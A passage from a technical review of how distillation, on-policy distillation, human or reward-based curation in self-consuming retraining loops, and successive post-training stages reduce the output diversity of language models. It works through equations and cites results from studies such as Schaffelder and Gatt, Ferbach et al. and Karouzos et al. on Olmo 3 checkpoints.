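An exception occurs when developers make several passes over a dataset with only one answer per prompt. If the student memorizes those answers, its training loss is very low, so by the same equation its entropy on those prompts must also be low, even if the teacher would have given many different answers. Sampling several answers to each prompt should reduce this risk.

Students also pick up the form of their teacher's answers. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts wrote reasoning about as long as their own teacher's. They picked up skill less reliably. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the test benchmark, but its student was the weakest, at 19.7. The best student scored 22.8.

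### How many teachers, and how alike

Suppose teacher A gives the river, thief and weaver metaphors probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and teacher B gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each teacher has a collision probability of 0.66. A student trained on equal numbers of answers from both learns probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which lowers its collision probability to about 0.42. If B had the same probabilities as A, the student's collision probability would be 0.66.

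For k teachers who supply equal numbers of answers, two random answers come from the same teacher with probability 1/k. The collision probability of the whole set is therefore

C = C_same / k + (1 − 1/k) C_different

where C_same is the average chance that two answers from one teacher match, and C_different is the average chance that answers from two different teachers match. Adding teachers shrinks the first term, but C can never fall below C_different unless the new teachers are less alike than the old ones.

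The same formula works for average embedding similarity. With Davey and colleagues' figures of 0.857 within a model and 0.750 between models, pooling two models would give about 0.80, and pooling ten would give 0.76. Adding more models would never lower it to the human figure of 0.657. This projection is rough because it assumes that the student reproduces the pool exactly, but it suggests that the first few extra teachers bring most of the benefit.

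Using several teachers adds less diversity when the teachers are related. Zucchet and Linderman used three Qwen3 chat models of different sizes as teachers and found that their entropies were almost the same. Qwen's developers had distilled all three from the same larger models, and earlier work found that teachers from one training pipeline predict nearly identical next tokens. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that similarity between teachers also explains the narrowness of Olmo 3's reasoning model, whose SFT answers came from two teachers.

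Using more teachers may also help in later training. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on equal numbers of solutions from one to five teachers, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each student. Students trained on five teachers scored higher than those trained on one in all eight combinations of benchmark and training set, on both pass@1 and pass@64. Because they were more accurate on a single attempt, their higher pass@64 is not clear evidence of greater variety. Each condition also had only one training run.

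### One source, several sources and human answers

*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares sources most directly. It used Dolly, a set of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers, and held out a tenth for testing. In the single-source datasets, one Llama 3.1 model answered every training prompt. In the multi-source datasets, Llama and three models from other families each answered a random quarter of the training prompts. A third kind of dataset kept the human answers.

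They built the generated datasets with small models (7 to 10 billion parameters), medium ones (70 to 123 billion) and large ones such as Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. All the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned the 8B and 70B chat versions of Llama 3.1 and measured how rarely the students' answers reused short word sequences, on a scale where 100 means no overlap:

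| Student | Size of source models | Within an answer: one source | Within an answer: four sources | Between answers: one source | Between answers: four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Small | 73.1 | 75.5 | 53.7 | 53.0 |
| 70B | Small | 73.8 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 70B | Medium | 75.8 | 77.4 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| 70B | Large | 77.5 | 78.8 | 57.2 | 61.7 |

Four sources gave more varied wording in seven of the eight comparisons. The four differences within answers are small, and only two passed the study's significance threshold. For the 70B student, human data gave the highest score within answers, 80.6, and about equalled the best multi-source result between answers, at 61.5. But for the 8B student, it gave the lowest score between answers, 52.1.

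Semantic diversity hardly changed. The average embedding distance between answers was 0.954 to 0.957 after single-source training, 0.945 to 0.955 after multi-source training, and about 0.97 after training on human answers. Schaffelder and Gatt found none of these differences significant. But this measure pools answers to different prompts, which are far apart in meaning whichever model writes them. None of the study's scores measures how much a student's answers to the same prompt would vary.

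The clearest benefit of using four sources instead of one was in predicting human text. The 8B model's perplexity on held-out human answers was 8.3 before fine-tuning. It rose to 11.0 after fine-tuning on one source and fell to 6.9 with four. Training on human answers lowered it to 4.3.

The single-source and multi-source datasets also differed in which models wrote the answers. The single source was always a Llama model, from the same family as the student, and in each size group Llama's answers had the least varied wording. The 8B Llama scored 75.8 for variety within answers, while the other three small models scored between 83.0 and 86.5. The multi-source datasets may therefore have helped because three quarters of their answers came from models with more varied wording, not because they mixed several models. Separate datasets from each of the other three models would distinguish these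 explanations. Schaffelder and Gatt also caution against crediting diversity of sources alone. Meta had already tuned both students, so the study can't show how a base model first becomes narrow.

### Learning from the teacher's scores

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher scores every token. The usual score is log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token), which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. Maximizing the average score minimizes the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher). As in RLVR, this objective only weakly penalizes the student for leaving out some of its target's options. The equation for cross-entropy training no longer applies, so the student can become narrower than its teacher.

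Zucchet and Linderman tested whether the narrowing comes from the direction of the KL divergence or from the student writing its own text. They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems with each combination of the two. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it, regardless of which teacher they used or who wrote the answers. Letting the student write the answers raised entropy slightly, but the direction of the divergence had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern was consistent. They also proved that the direction makes little difference when the student starts close to the teacher and can match it.

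Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, found that a 1.7-billion-parameter student was much more certain than its 8-billion-parameter teacher. High-entropy tokens, where several continuations were plausible, made up 18.5% of the teacher's text on competition mathematics problems but 6.8% of the student's. Adding forward KL at the positions where the teacher was uncertain raised pass@8 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the size of the student.

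The loss also appears when students make repeated attempts at a problem. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, trained two Qwen3 students to match versions of the same models that had gone through extra reinforcement learning on mathematics. Averaged over their four competition benchmarks, the scores in percent were:

| Model | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 |
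|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 19.6 | 47.3 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Teacher | 42.2 | 67.5 | 47.6 | 67.5 |
| Student after distillation | 41.0 | 63.6 | 46.4 | 65.0 |

The students solved far more problems than before, both in one attempt and in sixteen. But they trailed their teachers over sixteen attempts in all eight combinations of student and benchmark. In five of these, they also trailed on one attempt, so lower accuracy explains part of the gap. In the other three, the student beat its teacher on one attempt but trailed over sixteen, which is better evidence of narrower output.

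Yang and colleagues trace much of the narrowing to tokens on which teacher and student already nearly agree. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the distribution further, and these small updates add up because there are so many. To counter this, they multiply each narrowing update by |q − p| / (q + p), where p is the student's probability for the token and q is the teacher's. If p is 0.50 and q is 0.52, the update shrinks to about 2% of its original size. This raised pass@16 by 1.8 to 8.3 points over standard on-policy distillation.

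Even a teacher's prompt can make it narrow. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, gave the teacher a set of safety principles, which made its answers shorter and less diverse. They conclude that reverse KL then amplified this narrowing in the student. Safety improved, but judges preferred the student's answers to the original model's for helpfulness only 25% of the time. Adding forward KL raised this to 46% but lost most of the safety gain.

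*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies teachers whose prompt includes a correct solution. The student usually finds its most common solution first, so that solution is the most likely to appear in the prompt, and the teacher then favours solutions that resemble it. Suppose one correct solution is three times as likely as another, and the example in the prompt doubles the teacher's probability for the common one but leaves the other unchanged. Without a further KL penalty, self-distillation's optimum raises the ratio to 6:1, whereas RLVR's optimum would keep it at 3:1.

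Their experiments fit this prediction. On science questions, an Olmo 3 model trained by self-distillation scored 69.1% with one attempt and 75.5% with sixteen, while the same model trained by GRPO scored 62.0% and 84.0%. In a path-finding task, examples from other models did not prevent the loss of diversity, however varied they were. The self-distilled models also had higher token entropy than the GRPO models on the science questions, even though they gained less from extra attempts. Token entropy is therefore weak evidence about how many different solutions a student can find, although Zucchet and Linderman rely on it, as do Jin and colleagues.

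### The teacher-checkpoint test

To find out how much of a student's narrowness comes from its teacher's preference tuning, researchers could take three checkpoints of one teacher: the base model, the model after SFT and the model after preference tuning. Each checkpoint would answer the same prompts at the same temperature, with no filtering. The researchers would then train three identical students, one on each set of answers, with equal token counts, and measure how much each student's answers vary when it gets the same prompt repeatedly.

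If D(x) is the diversity of a student trained on answers from checkpoint x, then D(SFT) − D(preference-tuned) is the diversity a student loses because its teacher was preference-tuned. A fourth student, trained on human answers to the same prompts, would help isolate the effect of generated text. Its diversity minus D(base) is the diversity lost in one round of training on text from an untuned model.

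A base model needs example answers in its prompt to answer questions reliably, and these can influence its answers, so all three checkpoints should be given the same examples. Tuned models may also write longer answers, which makes it hard to match both prompts and token counts. Researchers could solve this by choosing answers of similar length from a larger sample, using the same rule for every checkpoint. They would also need several students per checkpoint. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that differences between independently trained students grow in proportion to the noise in the teacher's output, so the base checkpoint, which probably gives the most varied answers, may need the most students.

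No published study appears to have run this test with diversity as the outcome. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models from the French company Mistral, has the closest comparison of teachers. It compares an SFT checkpoint and a preference-tuned checkpoint of a larger model as teachers during the student's SFT. The student always performed substantially better with the preference-tuned teacher, and the advantage lasted through the student's own preference tuning. This result gives developers a reason to choose preference-tuned teachers, whose narrowness is in question.

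Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, come closest to the controls. They tuned copies of Qwen3-32B either to accept or to avoid actions that risk harming people, and had both answer the same science and reasoning questions. They kept only questions that every version of the teacher answered correctly, then trained identical students on each teacher's answers. In test scenarios, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the risk-accepting one, although the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Teachers from another model family produced a weaker and less consistent effect. The same experiment would provide most of the missing test if it used the SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints as teachers and measured diversity instead of harm avoidance.

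## When preferences select the text used for retraining

People's choices often determine which generated text is used to train the next model. The image generator Midjourney offers four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public training set, collects only the enlarged images. Similarly, someone might ask a chatbot for several metaphors about time and post the best one online. A model trained on such picks learns from both generated text and human preferences, even if its developers never use preference tuning.

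### One round of selection

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop mathematically. In each round the current model generates K answers, and a person or a reward model picks one. If r(y) is the reward of answer y, the chance of picking answer k is

exp(r(yₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(yⱼ))

The next model trains on the picks alone. If it fits them perfectly, each answer's new probability is its old one times a multiplier:

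p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) H(y)

Here H(y) is K times the probability that y wins against K − 1 rivals drawn from the same model. It is above 1 if y wins with probability greater than 1/K, and below 1 if y wins less often than that. Since a probability can't exceed 1, H is at most K, so with two candidates an answer can at most double its share in one round. If the picks are random, H equals 1 for every answer and the model stays the same on average.

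Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

[(K − 1)/K] × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r_max)

where Var is the variance over the current model's answers and r_max is the highest reward available. The guaranteed rise is largest when the answers differ most in reward. But the average can never exceed exp(r_max), so the rises must eventually shrink to nothing, and the variance must shrink with them. In the long run, every answer that the model gives has the top reward.

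The loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to the answers with the highest reward, provided the starting model gave those answers some probability. They keep their original relative proportions, as they do at the optimum of RLVR when β approaches zero. Several different answers can therefore remain, but only if they tie for the highest reward. A learned reward model will rarely produce an exact tie because it scores answers on a continuous scale.

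### From rounds of selection to β

When K is large, the rivals' rewards average out, and the multiplier approaches exp(r(y)) divided by the current average of exp(r). Each round then multiplies every probability by exp(r(y)) and rescales. After t rounds,

p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) exp(t r(y))

The KL-regularized optimum of preference tuning is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). After t rounds of selection, the retraining loop produces the same distribution if it starts from the reference model, uses the same reward, and β = 1/t. Ferbach and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Ten rounds of selection therefore have the same effect as one preference-tuning run at β = 0.1, and each additional round has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty further.

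The table tracks the three metaphors through the loop, with a reward of 1 each for the river and the thief and 2 for the weaver. The last column gives the weaver's share when the selector chooses between only two candidates at a time.

| Round | Equivalent β | River | Thief | Weaver | Collision probability | Weaver, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
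| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The shares in round 2 are the same as those for β = 0.1 in the earlier preference-tuning example, where the weaver's reward was only 0.2 higher than the others. In both cases the reward gap divided by β is 2. The variance of the reward rises from 0.16 to 0.24 in the first round, then falls toward zero, reaching 0.03 by the fifth. With two candidates the loop follows a similar path but needs about ten rounds to get as far as the other loop gets in five.

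The match with preference tuning is exact only under strong assumptions. The number of candidates must be unlimited, and the average of exp(r) must be finite at the start. The model must be able to represent any distribution and must fit the picks without error. There must be enough picks that no answer disappears by chance, the reward must stay the same in every round, and no other text can enter the training set. Real loops violate all of these assumptions to some degree. A loop with few picks per round, for example, also loses rare answers through resampling, as it would without selection.

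### What retained original data changes

Ferbach and colleagues also analyse loops that mix the picks with original data in every round. If s is the share of picks in the training set, then

p_{t+1}(y) = (1 − s) p_ref(y) + s p_t(y) H(y)

where p_ref is the distribution of the original data. The first term sets a floor under every answer. If half the training set is original, no metaphor can fall below half its original probability, however much the selectors dislike it.

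They prove that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value, and that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays below a fixed limit. The second result requires s, the share of the training data made up of picks, to be less than 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, as at Midjourney, the picks must make up less than a quarter of the training data. The limit on KL divergence is therefore no longer guaranteed when the number of candidates becomes very large, which is where the link to β holds, but the average of exp(r) still stays above its starting value.

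Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, derive the distribution on which a many-candidate loop settles if the reward stays fixed:

p(y) = (1 − s) p_ref(y) Z / (Z − s exp(r(y)))

where Z is the average of exp(r) under p itself. For the three metaphors with s = 0.5, this gives 0.35, 0.21 and 0.44. The weaver becomes the most common answer but does not take over, and collision probability is 0.36, slightly lower than at the start. The formula has the same shape as the optimum of preference tuning with a forward KL penalty, with exp(r) in place of the reward. A loop that keeps original data thus still resembles a kind of preference tuning, but its effective penalty no longer weakens with every round.

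Ferbach and colleagues experimented with toy distributions and CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, but not with language models. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 images, and a simulated selector kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator eventually produced almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier gave higher confidence to some classes than others. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward rose before levelling off.

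### Why the finished model cannot identify the process

Suppose one company runs five rounds of selection with many candidates, and another tunes the same starting model once at β = 0.2 with the same reward. In the idealized limit, the two models end up with the same output distribution, so no one could tell them apart with any prompt, diversity measure or number of samples.

Relaxing the assumptions is of limited help because an investigator seldom knows the reward. For any finished model that can give the same answers as its reference, the rearrangement behind DPO gives a reward under which that model is the optimum of preference tuning. So even if the output of a two-candidate loop fits no value of β under the reward its selectors used, it will fit preference tuning under some other reward.

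The training record can settle the question because it shows where the text came from, how many rounds there were, and who or what made the picks. An experiment can also isolate the effect of selection by adding an arm in which the model generates the same candidates per prompt but the picks are random. Any narrowing in that arm comes from resampling, decoding settings or fitting error, so the difference between the arms is due to selection. Both arms must keep the same number of picks. If the random arm in the CIFAR-10 experiment had trained on all 50,000 images instead of 2,500, it would have lost less diversity to resampling, and that difference would have looked like an effect of preferences.

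In the three-metaphor example, this design would show that most of the diversity loss comes from an interaction between selection and repeated retraining. One round of selection lowers collision probability from 0.38 to 0.35. Five rounds with random picks leave it at 0.38, ignoring sampling loss, while five rounds with selection raise it to 0.95. Neither preferences nor recursion alone explains this result, because the narrowing requires a reward that is applied repeatedly.

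### Reinforcement learning also trains on its own output

On-policy reinforcement learning, the usual form of RLHF and RLVR, is recursive training in a literal sense, because it trains a model on answers that the model has just generated. Iterative DPO does the same in larger steps. *Supplement Generation Training for Enhancing Agentic Task Performance* (2026) describes a version of iterative DPO in which the current model generates the pairs that train its successor. The texts that raise a second model's success rate on its task become the preferred half of a pair, which the paper likens to natural selection.

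Reinforcement learning and DPO differ from an unselected loop because they train on a reward. When all the answers to a prompt earn the same reward, they give GRPO no learning signal, while an unselected loop trains on them anyway and drifts with random variation in the sample. Reinforcement learning and DPO also make losing answers less likely, while a loop based on imitation only copies the answers it receives. A working KL penalty also keeps the model close to a fixed reference, which an unselected loop lacks unless its developers keep human text or restart from the base model.

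Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two kinds of loop in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They gave each starting model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and measured whether it grew as models trained on their predecessors' output. With SFT, the trait mostly persisted or faded. In a variant that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, it grew in only 12 of 270 trials. The few cases of growth under SFT were also fragile. In one case, adding two examples to the 24 that had instilled the trait made it fade instead of grow, and none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the original result.

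Under DPO, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected. The trait grew across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the previous weights, but mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model, so a preference signal was not enough by itself. At the exact DPO optimum, each cycle would multiply the log-ratio between the current and initial models' probabilities by 1/β with restarts and by 1 + 1/β without them. At β = 0.1, one of the values they used, these factors are 10 and 11. Both versions would therefore amplify the trait strongly at the optimum, so the restarted runs probably stopped far short of it.

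A trait can also grow without the output narrowing. In the DPO runs, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities at first rose along with the trait, and it fell in the runs where the text became incoherent. The datasets were small, and GPT-4o-mini was the only judge of both the trait and the coherence of the answers.

### When correctness is the filter

A selector need not have tastes. Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, used correctness. In each round a model wrote ten solutions to every training problem, and the researchers discarded the wrong ones. They then fine-tuned the model on a sample of the rest, with at most one solution per problem. Every round's data replaced the last, so no human solutions entered the loop. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google, on 500 school mathematics problems:

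| Training data | pass@1 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.9% | 76.0% |
| 2,000 of its own solutions, unfiltered | 45.1% | 71.6% |
| 2,000 of its own correct solutions, one round | 52.5% | 83.0% |
| The same, four rounds | 57.6% | 83.2% |
| 2,000 human solutions | 45.5% | 83.0% |
| 6,000 human solutions | 44.0% | 85.6% |

The unfiltered row resembles the random-selection arm described above, though it covers only one round. Filtering raised both scores by a wide margin. Without it, the model solved slightly more problems on the first attempt but fewer within twenty attempts, which is what a loss of variety would produce. The drop was 22 of the 500 problems, so the evidence is only suggestive.

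Theory predicts the plateau in pass@20 because, after one round with a perfect filter for correctness, there is nothing left to filter out. The later gains in pass@1 would then come from the model fitting its data gradually over several rounds.

Costello and colleagues first interpret the flat pass@20 as a sign that the model kept its diversity. Later in the paper they take it as a possible sign of mode collapse, and concede that the model's outputs had become less varied. Pass@20 can't show which interpretation is right, because it also depends on accuracy. Counting distinct correct solutions per problem would have shown directly whether diversity fell.

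They also argue that fine-tuning on correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning. Their derivation assumes that a right and a wrong solution produce equal and opposite gradients wherever they differ, which is not true in general. A simpler argument doesn't need this assumption. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the average policy gradient is the average gradient of log π(y) over the model's samples, with wrong answers contributing zero. This has the same direction as the SFT gradient on the filtered set, as long as filtering doesn't change each problem's share of the samples. The directions match only at the start of each round, because the model then changes while its training data stays fixed.

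A filter can reward variety as well as correctness. *Formal Disco* (2026) trained a coding model on its own formally verified programs, using a method that favours a wide spread of program features. The entropy of those features tended to rise over five rounds, and it ended higher than in the starting programs, which Claude models had written, for all but one combination of feature and programming language. The study measured the same features that the method was designed to spread out, so the result does not show that other kinds of variety survived. The questions that a model sets itself can also become less varied. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), a self-training method called R-Zero repeated its earlier questions more with each round, and a modified method reduced the repetition.

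### Several conflicting preferences

Different people pick different things. Falahati and colleagues model this by drawing a reward at random for each pick, r₁ with probability q and r₂ otherwise. With many candidates the update is

p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y) [q exp(r₁(y))/Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(y))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). These averages protect diversity. As the first group's favourite becomes common, Z₁ grows and the favourite's advantage shrinks, because it increasingly competes against copies of itself. If each group cares little for the other's favourite, the first group's favourite settles at a share close to q.

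The mixture does not preserve every answer. Suppose half the selectors give the river metaphor a reward of 3 and the weaver metaphor 0, and the other half do the reverse. If both groups give the thief metaphor 2, the loop ends with half the answers using the river, half using the weaver and none using the thief, even though the thief was everyone's second choice. If both groups give the thief 2.5 instead, the loop ends with only this compromise answer. Falahati and colleagues saw a similar switch in a toy experiment, where two preferred regions merged into one when their centres were less than about 2 units apart.

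On CIFAR-10, the researchers measured the entropy of the classes that the generator produced, which is at most 2.30 for ten equally common classes. Entropy fell to 0.03 with one preferred class, but was 1.10 with two equally influential preferences and 1.69 with five. Unequal influence preserved much less diversity, with an entropy of 0.79 for a 40/60 split and only 0.04 for a 30/70 split. Two classes in a 30/70 ratio would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority preference had far less effect than the idealized theory predicts for well-separated preferences. In the text experiment, the researchers used GPT-2 with rewards for different output lengths. Lengths stayed more varied when the two targets were further apart, but the researchers did not measure the variety of the content.

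### Preferences that follow the model

Selectors may also come to like whatever they see most. Wei and colleagues model this by letting selectors' preferences drift toward the average features of the current model's output. They prove that, without original data, any answer can take over permanently if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the selectors' preferences.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, selectors who began by preferring aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and selectors who began by preferring cats drove the same model toward cats. But preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so a fixed preference would probably have had much the same result. The researchers report that changing the rate of drift mainly affected how fast preferences moved, and that one class still came to dominate.

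Original data again limited the damage. When it made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal with either starting preference. At 50%, four classes that had started at 10% each ended between 5.9% and 7.7%. The paper also proves that with enough original data, every starting point leads to the same outcome. At this experiment's settings, however, the proof applies only if the picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, so it does not cover the stability observed at 90%.

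Drifting preferences could also make it unreliable to test for selection by repeating a retraining loop and checking whether the same answer always wins. Small chance differences in early rounds might push preferences in different directions, so the winning answer would vary between runs. Selection would have caused the loss, but the results would look like pure resampling loss.

### Models that train on each other's picks

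Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's output. When a single model trains on its own output, more selection brings that output closer to the selectors' preferences. With two models, more selection can move the output further from those preferences, because some of the selected text or images come from a model that serves people with different preferences.

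One study trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one for selectors who liked warm colours and one for selectors who liked cool colours. Half of the training data was real images and half was generated images that the selectors had picked. The warm model was then given extra picks, which raised the selected share to 60% and lowered the real share to 40%, so selection was not the only thing that changed. The warm model's reward went up when at most 30% of its generated data came from the cool model, and went down when the share was larger. The study measured reward rather than diversity. A small test with a half-billion-parameter language model found almost no change in reward on the models' own tasks.

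Models can also grow alike without any selection. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, prove that exchanging generated data shrinks the differences between models in a network, and support this with tests on toy data and CIFAR-10. For example, suppose each of two models trains half on its own human text and half on the other's output, and fits the mixture perfectly. Each converges to two-thirds of its own human distribution plus one-third of the other's, so the difference between the models falls to a third of the difference between their human sources. Diversity across models drops, but each model's output can become more varied because it now includes text that only the other model's human writers would have produced.

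## What comparisons of successive checkpoints show

Some developers publish the checkpoints they saved between training stages, so other researchers can look for the stage at which a model's output narrowed. The usual method is to give the same prompts to the base model and to its successors after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and to sample several answers to each prompt. Each stage gets credit for the change in diversity since the previous checkpoint. If D₀ is the base model's score and Dₖ is the score after stage k, then

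change at stage k = 100 × (Dₖ − Dₖ₋₁) / D₀

Karouzos and colleagues had one series of models summarize news articles from the XSum dataset. The mean embedding distance between summaries of the same article was 0.451 for the base model, 0.090 after SFT, 0.064 after DPO and 0.092 after reinforcement learning. As percentages of the base model's distance, the changes at each stage were −80% for SFT, −6% for DPO and +6% for reinforcement learning.

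These percentages always add up to the total change, whatever caused it. A researcher can use them to see when the loss happened, but not how the model would have turned out without a given stage.

### Three lineages from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues applied the method to 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. All descend from one base model, along three lines that they call lineages. Two of these, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data:

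| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | About 2.2 million examples without the reasoning, including function calls, from several sources such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 |
| DPO | About 200,000 pairs, with the larger of two models supplying the preferred answer | About 260,000 pairs from the same pool of prompts with reasoning switched off, plus longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model judged |
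| Reinforcement learning | Verifiable rewards, no KL penalty | The same method |

The third lineage, RL-Zero, consists of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Their rewards covered mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

The 15 test tasks ranged from summaries, programs and mathematics to stories and contested questions of value. Most had about 500 prompts. Each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6, and the researchers deleted the Think models' reasoning before scoring, so only the final answers counted. Averaged over the tasks, the changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's, were:

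| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8 in both the Think and Instruct lineages. But a length-adjusted count of distinct phrases was about a third higher for the final Think model than for the base model. In story writing, this count rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by phrase counts alone, post-training would have appeared to make the model more varied.

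Sampling settings explain little of the semantic loss. Lowering the base model's temperature from the 1.0 its developers recommend to 0.6 reduced its embedding distance by 11%, compared with a 62% drop at Think's SFT stage.

Some of the narrowing came with better answers. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The loss is more worrying on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, because Think kept only 22% of the base model's diversity there. A classifier still found slightly more contradiction than agreement among Think's answers, and slightly more agreement than contradiction among Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's answers reflected several viewpoints or were just inconsistent.

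The 93% for RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm when it follows neither SFT nor DPO. These models had learned little on several tasks, and training that barely changes a model's answers will preserve their variety. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved between 50% and 61% on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

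One RL-Zero model did improve a great deal. After longer training on code, it solved 67% of HumanEval's programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model. Its correct programs were less varied than the base model's and about as similar to one another as Think's. Their mean distance under a code-aware embedding was 0.124, compared with 0.168 for the base model and 0.126 for Think. Their structure was more varied than Think's, scoring 0.576 compared with 0.531, and slightly less varied than the base model's, which scored 0.590. This is only one model, but its results suggest that the 93% partly reflects how little most of the RL-Zero models changed.

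### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes gives less varied answers, and nobody would want the mistakes back. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity twice. Dₐ is the mean embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt. D_c is the distance among the correct ones, for prompts with at least two. The part of the loss that persists among correct answers is

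share = [D_c(base) − D_c(tuned)] / [Dₐ(base) − Dₐ(tuned)]

For the final Instruct model, their measurements give the following shares:

| Task | All answers: base → Instruct | Correct answers: base → Instruct | Share of loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
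| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The same calculation for the final Think model gives 95% on IFEval, about 70% on the three mathematics sets and 65% on MBPP. On most of these tasks, then, the models lost correct alternatives as well as wrong ones.

Karouzos and colleagues' own summary is similar for most tasks, with 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval. But their figure of 38% for MBPP doesn't fit their measurements, and may mistakenly be the share due to removing errors. They conclude from the two programming tasks that most of the loss in code is quality control, but only HumanEval supports that conclusion.

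The HumanEval result is also fragile. The base model solved only 14% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its D_c is calculated from at most about 23 of the 164 problems. These are presumably the easy ones, which often have one obvious solution. If this makes the base model's correct answers look uniform, the calculation understates how much variety tuning removed. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved at least twice would avoid this bias.

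Diversity among correct answers is useful when the final answer is chosen by vote. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think was nearly always right already. A fairer comparison uses two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model trained on mathematics had a D_c of 0.119 and gained 15 points from voting, while the Think model with its reasoning suppressed had a D_c of 0.055 and gained 7 points.

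### Answering without written reasoning

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models don't, so the format could have caused some of the difference between them. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each Think answer with an empty reasoning block, which made the model go straight to its final answer. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. Their embedding distances agree for most tasks but not for summaries:

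| Task | Base | Think | Think, reasoning suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
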